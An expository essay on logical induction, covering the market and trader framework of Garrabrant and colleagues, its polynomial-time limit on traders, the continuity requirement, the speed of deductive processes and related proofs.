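# Computational efficiency assumptions in logical induction

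## What logical induction is

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it computes more. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley treat such a probability as a price. A reasoner who gives a statement 70% probability will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner does well if no trading strategy that a computer can produce in polynomial time (roughly, without an explosion in the number of steps) can make unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper makes this standard precise, gives an algorithm that meets it, and derives many properties of sound reasoning from it. Although the theory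 is meant for reasoners with limited computing time, the standard sets a time limit only for the trading strategies, not for the reasoner.

### Uncertainty about computations

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running can still be unsure of its output. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the program's input may depend on a coin toss in another room, which creates empirical uncertainty. Alternatively, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the person may not have had time to work that out. This is logical uncertainty. Thinking alone, with no new observations of the world, can resolve only the logical uncertainty.

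Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a consequence of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so φ gets probability 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It rules out a probability of about 10%, which most people would think sensible for someone who has not done the calculation.

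The statistician I. J. Good made this complaint in 1950. In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that to comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general and concerns logical consequence itself. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a more everyday example. A first-year logic student draws up the truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Nobody would call the student irrational, but because the formula is a tautology, the standard theory says the student should have been certain before drawing the first row.

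Several authors have proposed suspending the offending rule until someone proves the implication. This removes the clash but does not settle what the probability should be before then, which is the main question.

### The Dutch book argument and its weakening

One cannot simply drop the rule, because a well-known argument supports the axioms of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own probabilities, that together lose money however things turn out. For example, someone who gives rain 60% and no rain 50% will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome, when exactly one of them will pay $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such cases to argue that degrees of belief should obey the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any betting odds that violate the axioms allow a Dutch book, and that a converse theorem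 shows that odds that obey them do not, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The same argument applies to logical truths, since a person who sells a $1 ticket on a logical truth for 60 cents is sure to lose 40 cents.

But the bookmaker has to know that the sentence is a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making book may depend on a very complicated logical truth, and that no procedure decides in general which sentences are logical truths. The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not in order to exploit the reasoner. A reasoner who is safe from every conceivable bookmaker must therefore be logically omniscient, which is a good reason to set a weaker standard.

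Hacking asked less of the reasoner by widening the set of possibilities used to judge whether a loss is sure. In Pettigrew's version, these are the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. The student with a half-finished truth table has not yet ruled out a world where Peirce's law fails, so selling the ticket at 60 cents is not a sure loss. Another way to ask less is to count only the books that a bookmaker with limited computing time could find. Garrabrant and colleagues do both. Their bookmakers are polynomial-time trading strategies, and they judge profit by the worlds that the proofs found so far leave open. They also let the reasoner lose money, as long as no strategy can keep taking it without limit.

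### Markets, proofs and worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price P_n(φ) is a rational number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability the reasoner gives to sentence φ on day n. "Computable" means only that some program will produce the price after finitely many steps. If prg is a program that takes a very long time to run, a market might price the sentence "prg(7)=0" at 50 cents on day 1 and 35 cents on day 2. Because the lists are dated, we can distinguish what a reasoner already has an opinion on from what it could work out with more computing. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fourteen or fifteen ones is.

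The proofs come from a deductive process, which is a computable, growing sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, .... The set D_n contains everything proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. "Logical Induction" also compares the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

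A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that makes everything in D_n true and obeys propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional logic rules out any world where both φ and its negation are true, but it treats "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" as unrelated statements, so a world where both hold stays plausible until the deductive process supplies the fact that they exclude each other. As D_n grows, some worlds stop being plausible. A share of φ settles once φ has the same truth value in every world that remains plausible.

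A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. Each strategy sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. For example, if φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ costs a net 60 cents. A strategy can also buy whichever of φ and not-not-φ is cheaper and sell the other, in proportion to the price gap. Traders may sell shares they do not own, in which case they receive the price now and owe $1 if the sentence is true. They have no starting capital and no credit limit.

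A trader exploits the market if the values of its total holdings, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The value after day n in one of these worlds is the cash the trader has received minus the cash it has paid, plus $1 for each share it holds of a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for each such share it owes.

### The case of "1+1=2"

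Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader who buys one share every day. Let t be the day "1+1=2" enters the deductive process, and assume the earlier sets don't settle it. After n days, the trader has spent n/2 dollars on n shares. The trader's net worth is n − n/2 = n/2 dollars in a world where the sentence is true, and −n/2 dollars in a world where it is false, because the shares are then worthless. Before day t, both kinds of world are plausible. From day t on, the sentence is true in every plausible world. If t is 10, the trader's account runs as follows.

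| Day | Shares held | Cash paid | Worst plausible net worth | Best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

The lowest valuation is −$4.50, on the day before the proof. In general, if the proof arrives on day t, the lowest valuation is −(t−1)/2 dollars. The highest valuation grows without bound, so the trader exploits the market. The same is true if the proof arrives on day 1,000,000 instead of day 10. The trader is then down $499,999.50 in the worst plausible world the day before, but this loss is still finite.

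Two variations on this case show what the parts of the definition do. Suppose first that the trader buys a 50-cent share every day in a sentence that the deductive process never settles. The trader's best plausible net worth again grows without limit, but the worst now falls without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market. Without the lower bound, any trader who kept making such bets would count as exploiting it. Suppose instead that the trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day, and the market prices it at 50 cents for the first thousand days and at $1 from then on. The trader's gain stops at $500, because each later share costs exactly what it pays, so this trader does not exploit the market either. A market can therefore be badly wrong about a sentence for any finite period and still meet the definition.

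A trader can also profit from shares that never settle. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If those prices persist and the trader keeps repeating the purchase, the profit grows without limit. The definition thus penalizes prices that are inconsistent with each other, even for sentences that the deductive process never proves or disproves.

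### Polynomial time

A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the size of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough line between feasible and infeasible computations. For an input of size n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence efficiently computable (e.c.) if some program writes out the nth member in time polynomial in n itself, rather than in the number of digits in n, the usual measure of input size. On day 1,000,000, a cubic limit on the day number allows a trader 10¹⁸ steps, whereas a cubic limit on its seven digits would allow only 343. The looser limit suits traders because a strategy may refer to the price of a sentence on every earlier day, and writing down such an order takes at least n steps. For example, the proof that prices converge uses a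 trader whose order for day n contains 3n+2 equations.

The same definition applies to sequences of sentences, where it limits only the time it takes to write each sentence. The sentences "prg(1)=0", "prg(2)=0", "prg(3)=0" and so on form an e.c. sequence however long prg takes to run, since one can write "prg(1000)=0" without running prg. Finding out whether that sentence is true may take a very long time.

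### The criterion and the existence theorem

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The choice of polynomial time as the standard of efficiency is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, that this choice is not crucial to the definition.

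An informal example shows why such a weak condition might amount to good reasoning. Suppose that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and that the market keeps underpricing sentences stating this. A trader who has noticed the pattern can buy them, wait for the proofs, and buy again with the proceeds. If no e.c. trader can do this indefinitely, the prices must come to reflect the pattern. The 2016 paper lists seventeen properties one might want in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its authors designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by e.c. traders, and they prove that ten more follow. They also acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources poorly, that it does not choose what to think about, and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

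The paper's main result, Theorem 3.6.1, is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion relative to it. This is not obvious, because a single sequence of prices has to withstand infinitely many e.c. traders. On each day the market gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences, so one can write the whole list down. A logical inductor therefore exists for any theory whose axioms a program can list, including Peano arithmetic. The proof is constructive and uses an algorithm called LIA, which takes account of more and more traders as the days pass and sets each day's prices so that their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

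All these definitions count time in days, but a day is only a number in a sequence and has no fixed length. Only the traders have a polynomial time limit. On day 100, a trader with a quadratic limit has about 10,000 steps to write an order. The deductive process must be computable, but it can be slow both to produce D_n and to reach any particular theorem. In the standard example, the crudest way to find D_100 is to check every string of up to 100 characters, and with an alphabet of fifty symbols there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ of those. The existence theorem guarantees that the inductor's prices are computable, but gives no bound on how long they take to compute. The prices for day 100 could take longer to compute than the universe has existed, and the market would still be a logical inductor.

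## The time limit on traders

A trader's time limit applies only to writing down its trading strategy for each day. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' general definition of an efficiently computable sequence (Definition 3.3.1), some program must, given only n, output the strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The program does not receive the prices, which may take far longer than polynomial time to compute. The limit also does not cover calculating how many shares the strategy buys or sells at those prices.

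### Prices as symbols

A trader can react to prices because its order is a formula in which prices appear as symbols. The symbol P_n(φ) stands for the price of φ on day n, whatever that turns out to be. An expressible feature is any formula built from these symbols and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum and the function 1/max(1, x). This function is a safe form of division because its denominator never falls below 1. Other functions can be built from these operations, such as the minimum of x and y, which is −max(−x, −y). The feature max(0, P_6(φ) − P_7(ψ)) is 0.3 if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ cost 20 cents on day 7, and 0 if ψ cost more than φ.

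A strategy pairs each of finitely many sentences with an expressible feature, which gives the number of shares to buy, or to sell if the number is negative.

For example, the strategy of trading φ against its double negation, ¬¬φ, takes this form on day 5:

- buy P_5(¬¬φ) − P_5(φ) shares of φ
- buy P_5(φ) − P_5(¬¬φ) shares of ¬¬φ

One of these numbers is the negative of the other, so the strategy always buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 55. The trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of ¬¬φ for 8.25 cents, which leaves 2.25 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and the 2.25 cents is profit. In dollars, the profit is the square of the price gap (0.15² = 0.0225). A trader who does this every day has a net worth equal to the sum of the squared gaps,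 which never falls below zero. In a logical inductor, that sum must therefore stay bounded, so the gap can exceed one cent on only finitely many days.

To write this order, a program only has to copy φ and the number of the day into a fixed template, which is quick even if the day's prices would take a century to compute. Finding the actual number of shares would require computing the prices, but the definition of exploitation does not require anyone to do so, since it refers only to what the trades are worth. LIA, the inductor from the existence proof, evaluates the orders itself when it sets prices, trying out candidate price lists until it finds a suitable one.

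Evaluating an order can take an enormous amount of computation even when the prices are known. The notation lets a trader name an intermediate result on one line and use it on later lines. Suppose an order has a hundred short lines, where the first is P_n(φ) and each later line is the square of the line before. If φ costs 50 cents, the last line has the value 1/2^(2⁹⁹), and writing out its denominator takes more than 6 × 10²⁹ binary digits.

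Named lines also keep orders short when a trader refers to its own past. The trader in the convergence proof buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when it is high, tracking its holdings so it never owns more than one share. In the paper's formulas, each day's holdings refer three times to the previous day's holdings. Substituting each formula into the next would give a formula for day 100 with 3⁹⁹ copies of the entry for day 1, more than 10⁴⁷. With named lines, the order for day 100 takes 302 equations.

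### A list of all efficient traders

The existence proof also uses the time limit. LIA must eventually take account of every trader in the permitted class, so it needs a program that lists them. If the class were all computable traders, with no time limit, there would be no such program. If there were one, a new trader could use it on day n to find the nth trader on the list, compute that trader's order for the day, and place the same order with one extra share of "1+1=2". The new trader would be computable, because it only has to run the listing program and then the nth trader, which always produces an order. But its order would differ from the first trader's on day 1, from the second's on day 2, and so on, so it would not be on the list.

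Listing all programs would not work, because some run forever on some days and LIA would wait forever for their orders. No general test can identify these programs in order to exclude them.

Proposition 5.3.1 solves the problem by using a function called ECT to limit how long each machine runs. ECT takes a machine M, a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients, and a day n, and runs M on input n for at most f(n) steps. If M stops by then and its output is a valid strategy for day n, ECT returns that strategy. Otherwise ECT returns the zero order, which trades nothing. A program can list every pair of a machine and a polynomial, and each pair defines one trader.

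Every trader on this list is efficiently computable, because ECT cuts off each run after polynomially many steps and always returns a valid order. Every efficiently computable trader is also on the list, because some machine computes it within some polynomial time bound, and when ECT receives that machine and that polynomial, the machine finishes before the cutoff. The list can therefore be built without checking whether a given machine runs in polynomial time, which no program can decide in general.

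A machine may appear on the list with a clock that is too short for it. If it needs n³ steps on day n and the clock allows 100n, it trades for the first ten days and never again. This does no harm, because the shortened version is also an efficient trader, and the complete version appears elsewhere on the list with every polynomial that gives it enough time.

The argument against the earlier list does not work against this one. A trader that adds a share to the nth trader's order on day n has to run the nth machine for up to f_n(n) steps. The exponents of the polynomials f_n have no upper limit, so no single polynomial bounds the new trader's running time on every day. The new trader is computable but not efficiently computable, so it does not belong on the list.

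On day n, LIA takes the first n traders on the list, caps what each can lose, and combines their orders into a single trader, with weights that shrink along the list. The kth trader can't trade before day k, but this changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so a trader that could exploit the market still can. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any trader on the list exploits the market, the combined trader does too, so LIA only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting it.

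This argument works for any class of traders that a program can list, provided each trader delivers a valid order every day. The time limit could therefore allow some multiple of n² steps, or of 2ⁿ steps, instead of any polynomial number of steps. Some limit is necessary, however, because for theories such as Peano arithmetic, every computable market can be exploited by some computable trader.

### Why polynomial time

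Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose polynomial time for its convenient closure properties. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a polynomial-time algorithm that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time overall. For example, if a program calls a subroutine n² times and each call takes n³ steps, the calls take n⁵ steps in total.

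The proofs in the 2016 paper use this property repeatedly. Many of their traders base their trades on their earlier ones, which requires writing out all their earlier strategies again. If each strategy takes at most n² steps to write out, n of them take up to about n³. That is still polynomial, but a quadratic limit might exclude the resulting trader. Other proofs build one trader that runs the first n traders of a sequence on day n. A single exponent must then bound the running time of every trader in the sequence. If the kth trader took n^k steps on day n, the nth trader alone would take nⁿ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

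Whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time also does not depend on whether the machine has one memory tape or two, and it rarely depends on how inputs are encoded. Under a limit such as linear time, these details could change which traders are permitted, and so which markets count as logical inductors.

The choice also follows a convention in complexity theory, which treats polynomial time as the standard for feasible computation. But the limit on traders is much more generous than the usual one, because it is polynomial in n itself rather than in its number of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of factoring a number x by dividing it by every smaller number, which takes a number of divisions proportional to x. It counts this method as exponential, since a binary number of only 60 digits already exceeds the age of the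 universe in seconds. Under Definition 3.3.1, a trader has time on day n to factor n this way.

A result that Aaronson describes is further evidence that the class is natural. In 1965 Alan Cobham characterized the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines or running times. He started from a few simple functions, including addition and multiplication, and closed them under composition (feeding the output of one function into another) and a restricted form of repetition. The smallest class that satisfies these rules is exactly the polynomial-time functions. One of the starting functions and the restriction on repetition look as if Cobham picked them to give this answer, but Aaronson reports that other researchers found characterizations in the 1990s that avoid this problem.

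Aaronson uses Cobham's result in an argument about logical omniscience that Garrabrant and colleagues name as one of their inspirations. Aaronson asks which infinite families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable time, rather than which individual facts the person knows. A person may quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 and yet be unable to name the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions. Aaronson sees no contradiction here, because the questions belong to different families, and a fast method for multiplying need not supply a fast method for factoring. One can also assume that people can combine all the fast methods they know without making them omniscient, since by Cobham's theorem the combinations never go beyond polynomial time. Aaronson does not think this solves the problem of omniscience, because it handles only the limiting case in which the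 questions grow without bound.

The same polynomial time limit applies to traders. It doesn't prevent a trader from using any particular fact, because a trader's program can contain any finite list of facts. For example, some efficiently computable trader has the correct outputs of prg on its first million inputs written into its program, even if nobody has ever computed them. The limit does restrict which patterns a trader can use, because no finite list covers the outputs on all inputs. To profit from those outputs indefinitely, a trader needs a rule that stays fast as n grows.

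None of these reasons makes polynomial time essential. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the framework would work just as well with linear-time traders, although some of the properties they prove would be lost. They expect stricter limits, such as n² steps, to yield "dumber" inductors that run faster, and looser limits to yield smarter ones that run more slowly.

### Impractical polynomials

An obvious objection is that many polynomial-time procedures are hopelessly slow. A trader with a limit of n¹⁰⁰ steps may take 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10. A large constant can also make a trader too slow, even if the exponent is small. Aaronson supposes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Because the board has a fixed size, this number is a constant, and a trader that spent that many steps every day would count as efficient. Yet the definition excludes a trader that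 needs 1.00000001ⁿ steps on day n, even though that is only about 22,000 steps on day one billion.

Aaronson replies that polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" so often that complexity theorists are now comfortable treating the two as the same. He argues from this experience that claims about growth rates deserve some trust until a particular case proves them misleading. He considers why the two match so often an open philosophical question.

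The reply does not carry over easily to logical induction, because the experience comes from algorithms that people use, and nobody runs these traders. But the objection also matters less here. Calling an n¹⁰⁰ algorithm feasible claims too much, but in logical induction each additional trader makes the test harder for the market to pass. A market that withstands all polynomial-time traders also withstands those that finish within n² steps, so including the impractical ones does not weaken the guarantee. LIA does have to simulate them, which makes an already slow algorithm slower.

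The traders in the proofs are also much faster than the definition requires. Those that force the limiting prices to obey the laws of probability take about log n steps to write an order. The trader that prevents the market from giving a limiting probability of 0 to a sentence that the theory cannot refute takes about n³ log n steps. The exponent is higher when a theorem concerns a sequence of sentences that are slow to write, because the trader has to write them too.

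A logical inductor might lose money without limit to the excluded trader whose running time is 1.00000001ⁿ. This gap matters less than it seems to, because the trader runs quickly only for the first few billion days, and the criterion does not limit how much a market can lose to any trader over a finite period.

### Continuity

A time limit alone would not make logical inductors possible, because some very fast traders could beat any market. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Peano arithmetic can express such sentences about a computable market. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. If it buys, χ is true, and the trader gains more than 50 cents once the sentence settles. If it sells, χ is false, and the trader gains the sale price, which is at least 50 cents. The trader can repeat this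 every day with a new sentence. Writing the order takes almost no time, so no reasonable time limit would exclude this trader.

The requirement that orders depend continuously on prices excludes this trader. A continuous version must move gradually from buying to selling. For example, it could buy max(−1, min(1, 100 × (1/2 − P_n(χ)))) shares. It would then buy one share at 49 cents or less, half a share at 49.5 cents, and none at 50 cents. Above 50 cents, it would sell. The market can set the price at exactly 50 cents, where the trader does nothing.

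Garrabrant and colleagues use continuity to show that suitable prices exist for any permitted order. Their rule for adjusting prices adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the order is continuous, so is the adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For the gradual trader in χ, the unchanged price is 50 cents. For the abrupt trader, the rule moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to 0, so it leaves no price unchanged.

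The language of expressible features permits only continuous operations, so any formula written in it is continuous. It excludes ordinary division because 1/x has no continuous value at zero. ECT checks a machine's output with a clock, which rejects orders that arrive too late, and a test for a valid strategy, which rejects orders outside the permitted language, including the abrupt order for χ.

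A trader can satisfy either the continuity requirement or the time limit without satisfying the other. For example, suppose a trader runs prg(n) to the end on day n, then buys a share of "prg(n)=0" if the output is 0 and sells a share otherwise. This trader is continuous because the number of shares it orders does not depend on prices. If prg takes more than polynomial time, and there is no faster way to find out whether its output is 0, only the time limit excludes this trader.

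## The deductive process and its speed

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical inductors as outpacing a slow deductive process, but their definition of a deductive process (Definition 3.2.1) sets no limit on how long a program may take to compute each day's set, D_n. D_n therefore need not match what one could prove with reasonable effort by day n. For results about a particular theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the process must also rule out, in the long run, exactly the worlds that contradict the theory, but it has no deadline for doing so.

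In the standard example, D_n contains the sentences that have proofs of at most n characters, and computing it takes more than polynomial time. Brute-force search takes exponential time, and a cleverer search could not reduce this to polynomial time, because the number of sentences in D_n grows exponentially with n. For example, Peano arithmetic has a short proof of every equation with the same string of ones and zeros on both sides, such as "1+0+1 = 1+0+1". The length of each proof grows only in proportion to the number of terms, but with thirty terms on each side there are already 2³⁰ such equations, more than a billion.

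The time it takes to compute a day's set is separate from the number of days before a theorem appears. Suppose a process releases, on day n, the theorems with proofs of up to 2ⁿ characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters then appears on day 20, instead of day 1,000,000 under a limit of n characters, but each day's set takes far longer to compute. Another process might release only the theorems with proofs of up to log₂ n characters. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are only about n^5.6 strings to check, so brute force takes polynomial time. However, a theorem whose shortest proof has 100 characters doesn't appear until day 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. All these processes meet the definition, and the existence theorem gives a logical inductor for each. One could always satisfy a polynomial time limit on deduction by releasing the theorems more slowly.

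No deductive process for Peano arithmetic settles every theorem by a day that can be computed from the theorem's length. Suppose a program could calculate, from the length of a sentence, a day by which the process would have settled it if it were a theorem. One could then compute D_n for that day and check whether the sentence follows from it by propositional logic. That would decide provability in Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

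### Bets that pay late

Many traders can ignore the deductive process. A trader who buys the cheaper of φ and ¬¬φ and sells the other makes its profit on the day it trades, regardless of what the deductive process proves later. But a trader who buys underpriced theorems has to wait for the deductive process to prove them before it gets its profit, and it can run out of money while it waits.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader who spends $1 every day on an investment, where the investment made on day n sells for $2 on day 4n. By day 100 the trader has spent $100 and sold the investments of the first 25 days for $50, so it is $50 behind if the rest are worthless, as they may be in some plausible world. By day 1,000 it is $500 behind. Although every investment doubles in value, the trader does not exploit the market, because its net worth has no lower bound.

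The remedy is to limit how much the trader has at stake in unsettled bets. The trader must therefore determine which of its earlier shares have settled, which depends on the deductive process. Its program receives only the day number as input. The program can contain a copy of the one that computes the deductive process, but running that copy to completion would usually exceed the time limit.

### The "maybe open" test

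The proof of Theorem 4.4.2 avoids this difficulty by letting the trader learn late whether a sentence has been proved or refuted. The theorem concerns an e.c. sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., each of which the deductive process eventually decides. In the simplest case, they are all theorems, like the statements that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2, and the trader buys them because the market keeps underpricing them.

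The proof starts from an exact test called Open, which may be extremely slow. Given a sentence φ and a day m, Open computes D_m. It then checks every assignment of true and false to the basic statements involved and keeps those that make all of D_m true. If the remaining assignments agree about φ, a share of φ has settled by day m, and Open returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1. With a hundred basic statements, Open has to check 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and computing D_m takes additional time.

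The trader uses a faster test called MO, for "maybe open". On day n, MO runs Open for each day m from 1 to n, stopping each run after n steps. If any run returns 0 within that limit, MO returns 0 and the trader treats the share as settled. Otherwise MO returns 1 and the trader treats the share as possibly unsettled. The n runs take at most n steps each, so the test takes about n² steps.

Suppose a share of φ settles on day 50, but running Open for day 50 takes 10¹² steps, and running it for any later day takes longer still. The trader will treat the share as possibly unsettled until day 10¹², the first day on which it allows that many steps. This delay is harmless because it only makes the trader more cautious. Treating an unsettled share as settled would let the trader risk more than it could afford, but MO never does this, because it returns 0 only after a completed check. A settled share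 also stays settled, because later sets contain everything in the earlier ones. The trader eventually recognizes every share that settles, because the necessary check takes finitely many steps and the limit rises every day.

The trader then limits its holdings that might be unsettled to one share in total. On day n it adds up its earlier purchases for which MO still returns 1 and subtracts the total from 1. The result, β_n, is the most it may buy that day. If 0.7 of a share might still be unsettled, the trader can buy at most 0.3 of a share of φ_n. Within this limit, the amount it buys rises gradually as the price falls, so the order stays continuous.

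The trader's program itself computes the results of MO and writes them into the order as zeros and ones. Its past purchases depend on prices, so it writes them as formulas. To write those formulas again, the program must also repeat its tests from earlier days, which takes only about n⁴ steps even when done crudely.

### Why late news does not save the market

Suppose the market sells each φ_n for 80 cents on day n, all the sentences are theorems, and the trader uses its whole allowance at that price. It buys one share, waits until MO recognizes the share as settled, and buys another. Each share earns a 20-cent profit. The table shows the results for three waiting times.

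| A share bought on day n is recognized as settled on | Days of the first six purchases |
|---|---|
| day n + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| day 10n | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 |
| day 2ⁿ | 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 |

By the sixth purchase, the trader has made $1 on the first five shares. In the last row, the sixth purchase happens on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. But the trader is never more than 80 cents behind in any plausible world, and its profit eventually passes any given amount. Since the definition of exploitation has no deadline, the trader exploits the market in all three cases. Suppose a less careful trader bought a share every day, and the share bought on day n settled on day 10n. On day 1,000, that trader would be $700 behind in a world where all the unsettled sentences are false.

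The market might underprice the sentences only on some days, and the trader misses opportunities if its allowance is used up on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it can't miss nearly all of them if the underpricing recurs forever. Suppose the trader's purchases after some day m totaled less than half a share. All its purchases up to day m would eventually be recognized as settled, leaving it an allowance of more than half a share. It would use that whole allowance the next time the price was low enough, contradicting the assumption. So the total number of shares it buys grows without limit.

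This argument works only if every sentence in the sequence is eventually decided. If the trader spent its whole allowance on a sentence that the process never proves or refutes, MO would return 1 for that share forever and the trader would never buy again. Theorem 4.4.2 therefore assumes that all the sentences are decidable, but assumes nothing about how soon they are decided.

The trader also works when only some of the sentences are true. Let φ_n state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit in time. Suppose 10% of these sentences are true, and no market-generable weighting picks out a group with a different proportion of true sentences. A market-generable weighting is a rule, written in polynomial time and allowed to depend continuously on prices, that selects or weights members of a sequence. If the price falls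 below 6 cents on infinitely many days, the trader can buy its full allowance at 6 cents or less, smaller amounts between 6 and 8 cents, and nothing above 8 cents.

The trader's own purchases form a market-generable weighting, so in the long run about 10% of the shares it buys must pay out. N shares cost at most 0.08N dollars and, once the proportion stays above 9%, will eventually pay at least 0.09N. At most one share can be unsettled at a time, so at most $1 of this payout can be outstanding. The trader's net worth is therefore at least 0.01N − 1 dollars in every plausible world, which grows without limit as N does.

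### Investments that need not settle

An appendix to the 2016 paper extends the method to traders who buy, wait for a better price and then sell. Such a trader may never need a proof of the sentence, because once it has sold everything it bought, its profit no longer depends on whether the sentence is true. It can still run out of money while it waits, like the trader who sells on day 4n.

The appendix considers a sequence of small traders, each guaranteed to eventually gain at least some fixed fraction of a dollar per share it buys or sells. A larger trader copies them all, scaling each one down to stay within a budget. Suppose the fraction is 30% and one of the small traders will trade ten shares in total. The larger trader treats this investment as mature once it has verified, within its time limit, that at least nine of the ten shares have been traded and that the small trader is at least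 $2 ahead in every plausible world. The remaining trades can lose at most $1, so the small trader is sure to gain at least $1, and the larger trader can release the budget it reserved. At any time, the larger trader has at most one share's worth of trades in investments it hasn't yet recognized as mature.

To reserve the right amount, the larger trader must express each small trader's total trading volume in advance as a formula in the prices. It also needs the actual prices of past trades, which may be as slow to compute as the deductive process. The market is computable, so the trader can run its program for a limited number of steps each day, and the same time-limited check covers both. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a logical inductor cannot keep offering such opportunities unless their size shrinks to zero, and several of their results about learning depend on this lemma.

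### What the speed does affect

The speed of the deductive process determines when shares settle, and so whether a particular trader exploits a particular market. In the earlier example, the market sells theorems for 80 cents and the trader buys one every day. If the process proves each theorem on the day the trader buys it, the trader gains 20 cents a day and exploits the market. If the proof of φ_n arrives on day 10n, the trader accumulates unproved shares and its possible losses grow without bound, so it does not exploit the market. The definition of a logical inductor therefore has to specify a deductive process, although the more careful trader exploits this market under either one.

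Slow settlement can also delay learning, because a trader whose budget is tied up in old shares cannot act on the next wrong price. But if every φ_n is a theorem, a logical inductor still learns to give φ_n a probability close to 1 by day n, however late the proofs arrive. A deductive process that is slow to compute directly slows LIA, which has to compute D_n in full every day to limit the traders' losses.

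### Processes that no program can compute

A deductive process may be as slow as one likes, but it must be computable. The "maybe open" test depends on this because the trader's program must contain a program for the process, and LIA needs one too. The requirement excludes a process that reports coin tosses or sensor readings, because in general no program can generate these in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the framework should extend to such cases. Some basic statements could describe bits of a webcam image and others arithmetic, so that one inductor would learn about both. They also mention adding one random bit to the market each day, but work out neither idea.

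Alex Mennen's *Logical Induction with incomputable sequences*, a short August 2017 post listed on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, describes a version of logical induction in which the trader no longer has to compute the deductive process for itself. On day n, the trader receives the day number and everything the process has produced up to day n − 1, and returns a trading strategy of the usual kind. The trader counts as efficiently computable if its running time is polynomial in n plus the total length of the sentences it receives. Mennen states that the definition of exploitation and the algorithm can be adapted in natural ways, but does not write out the proof.

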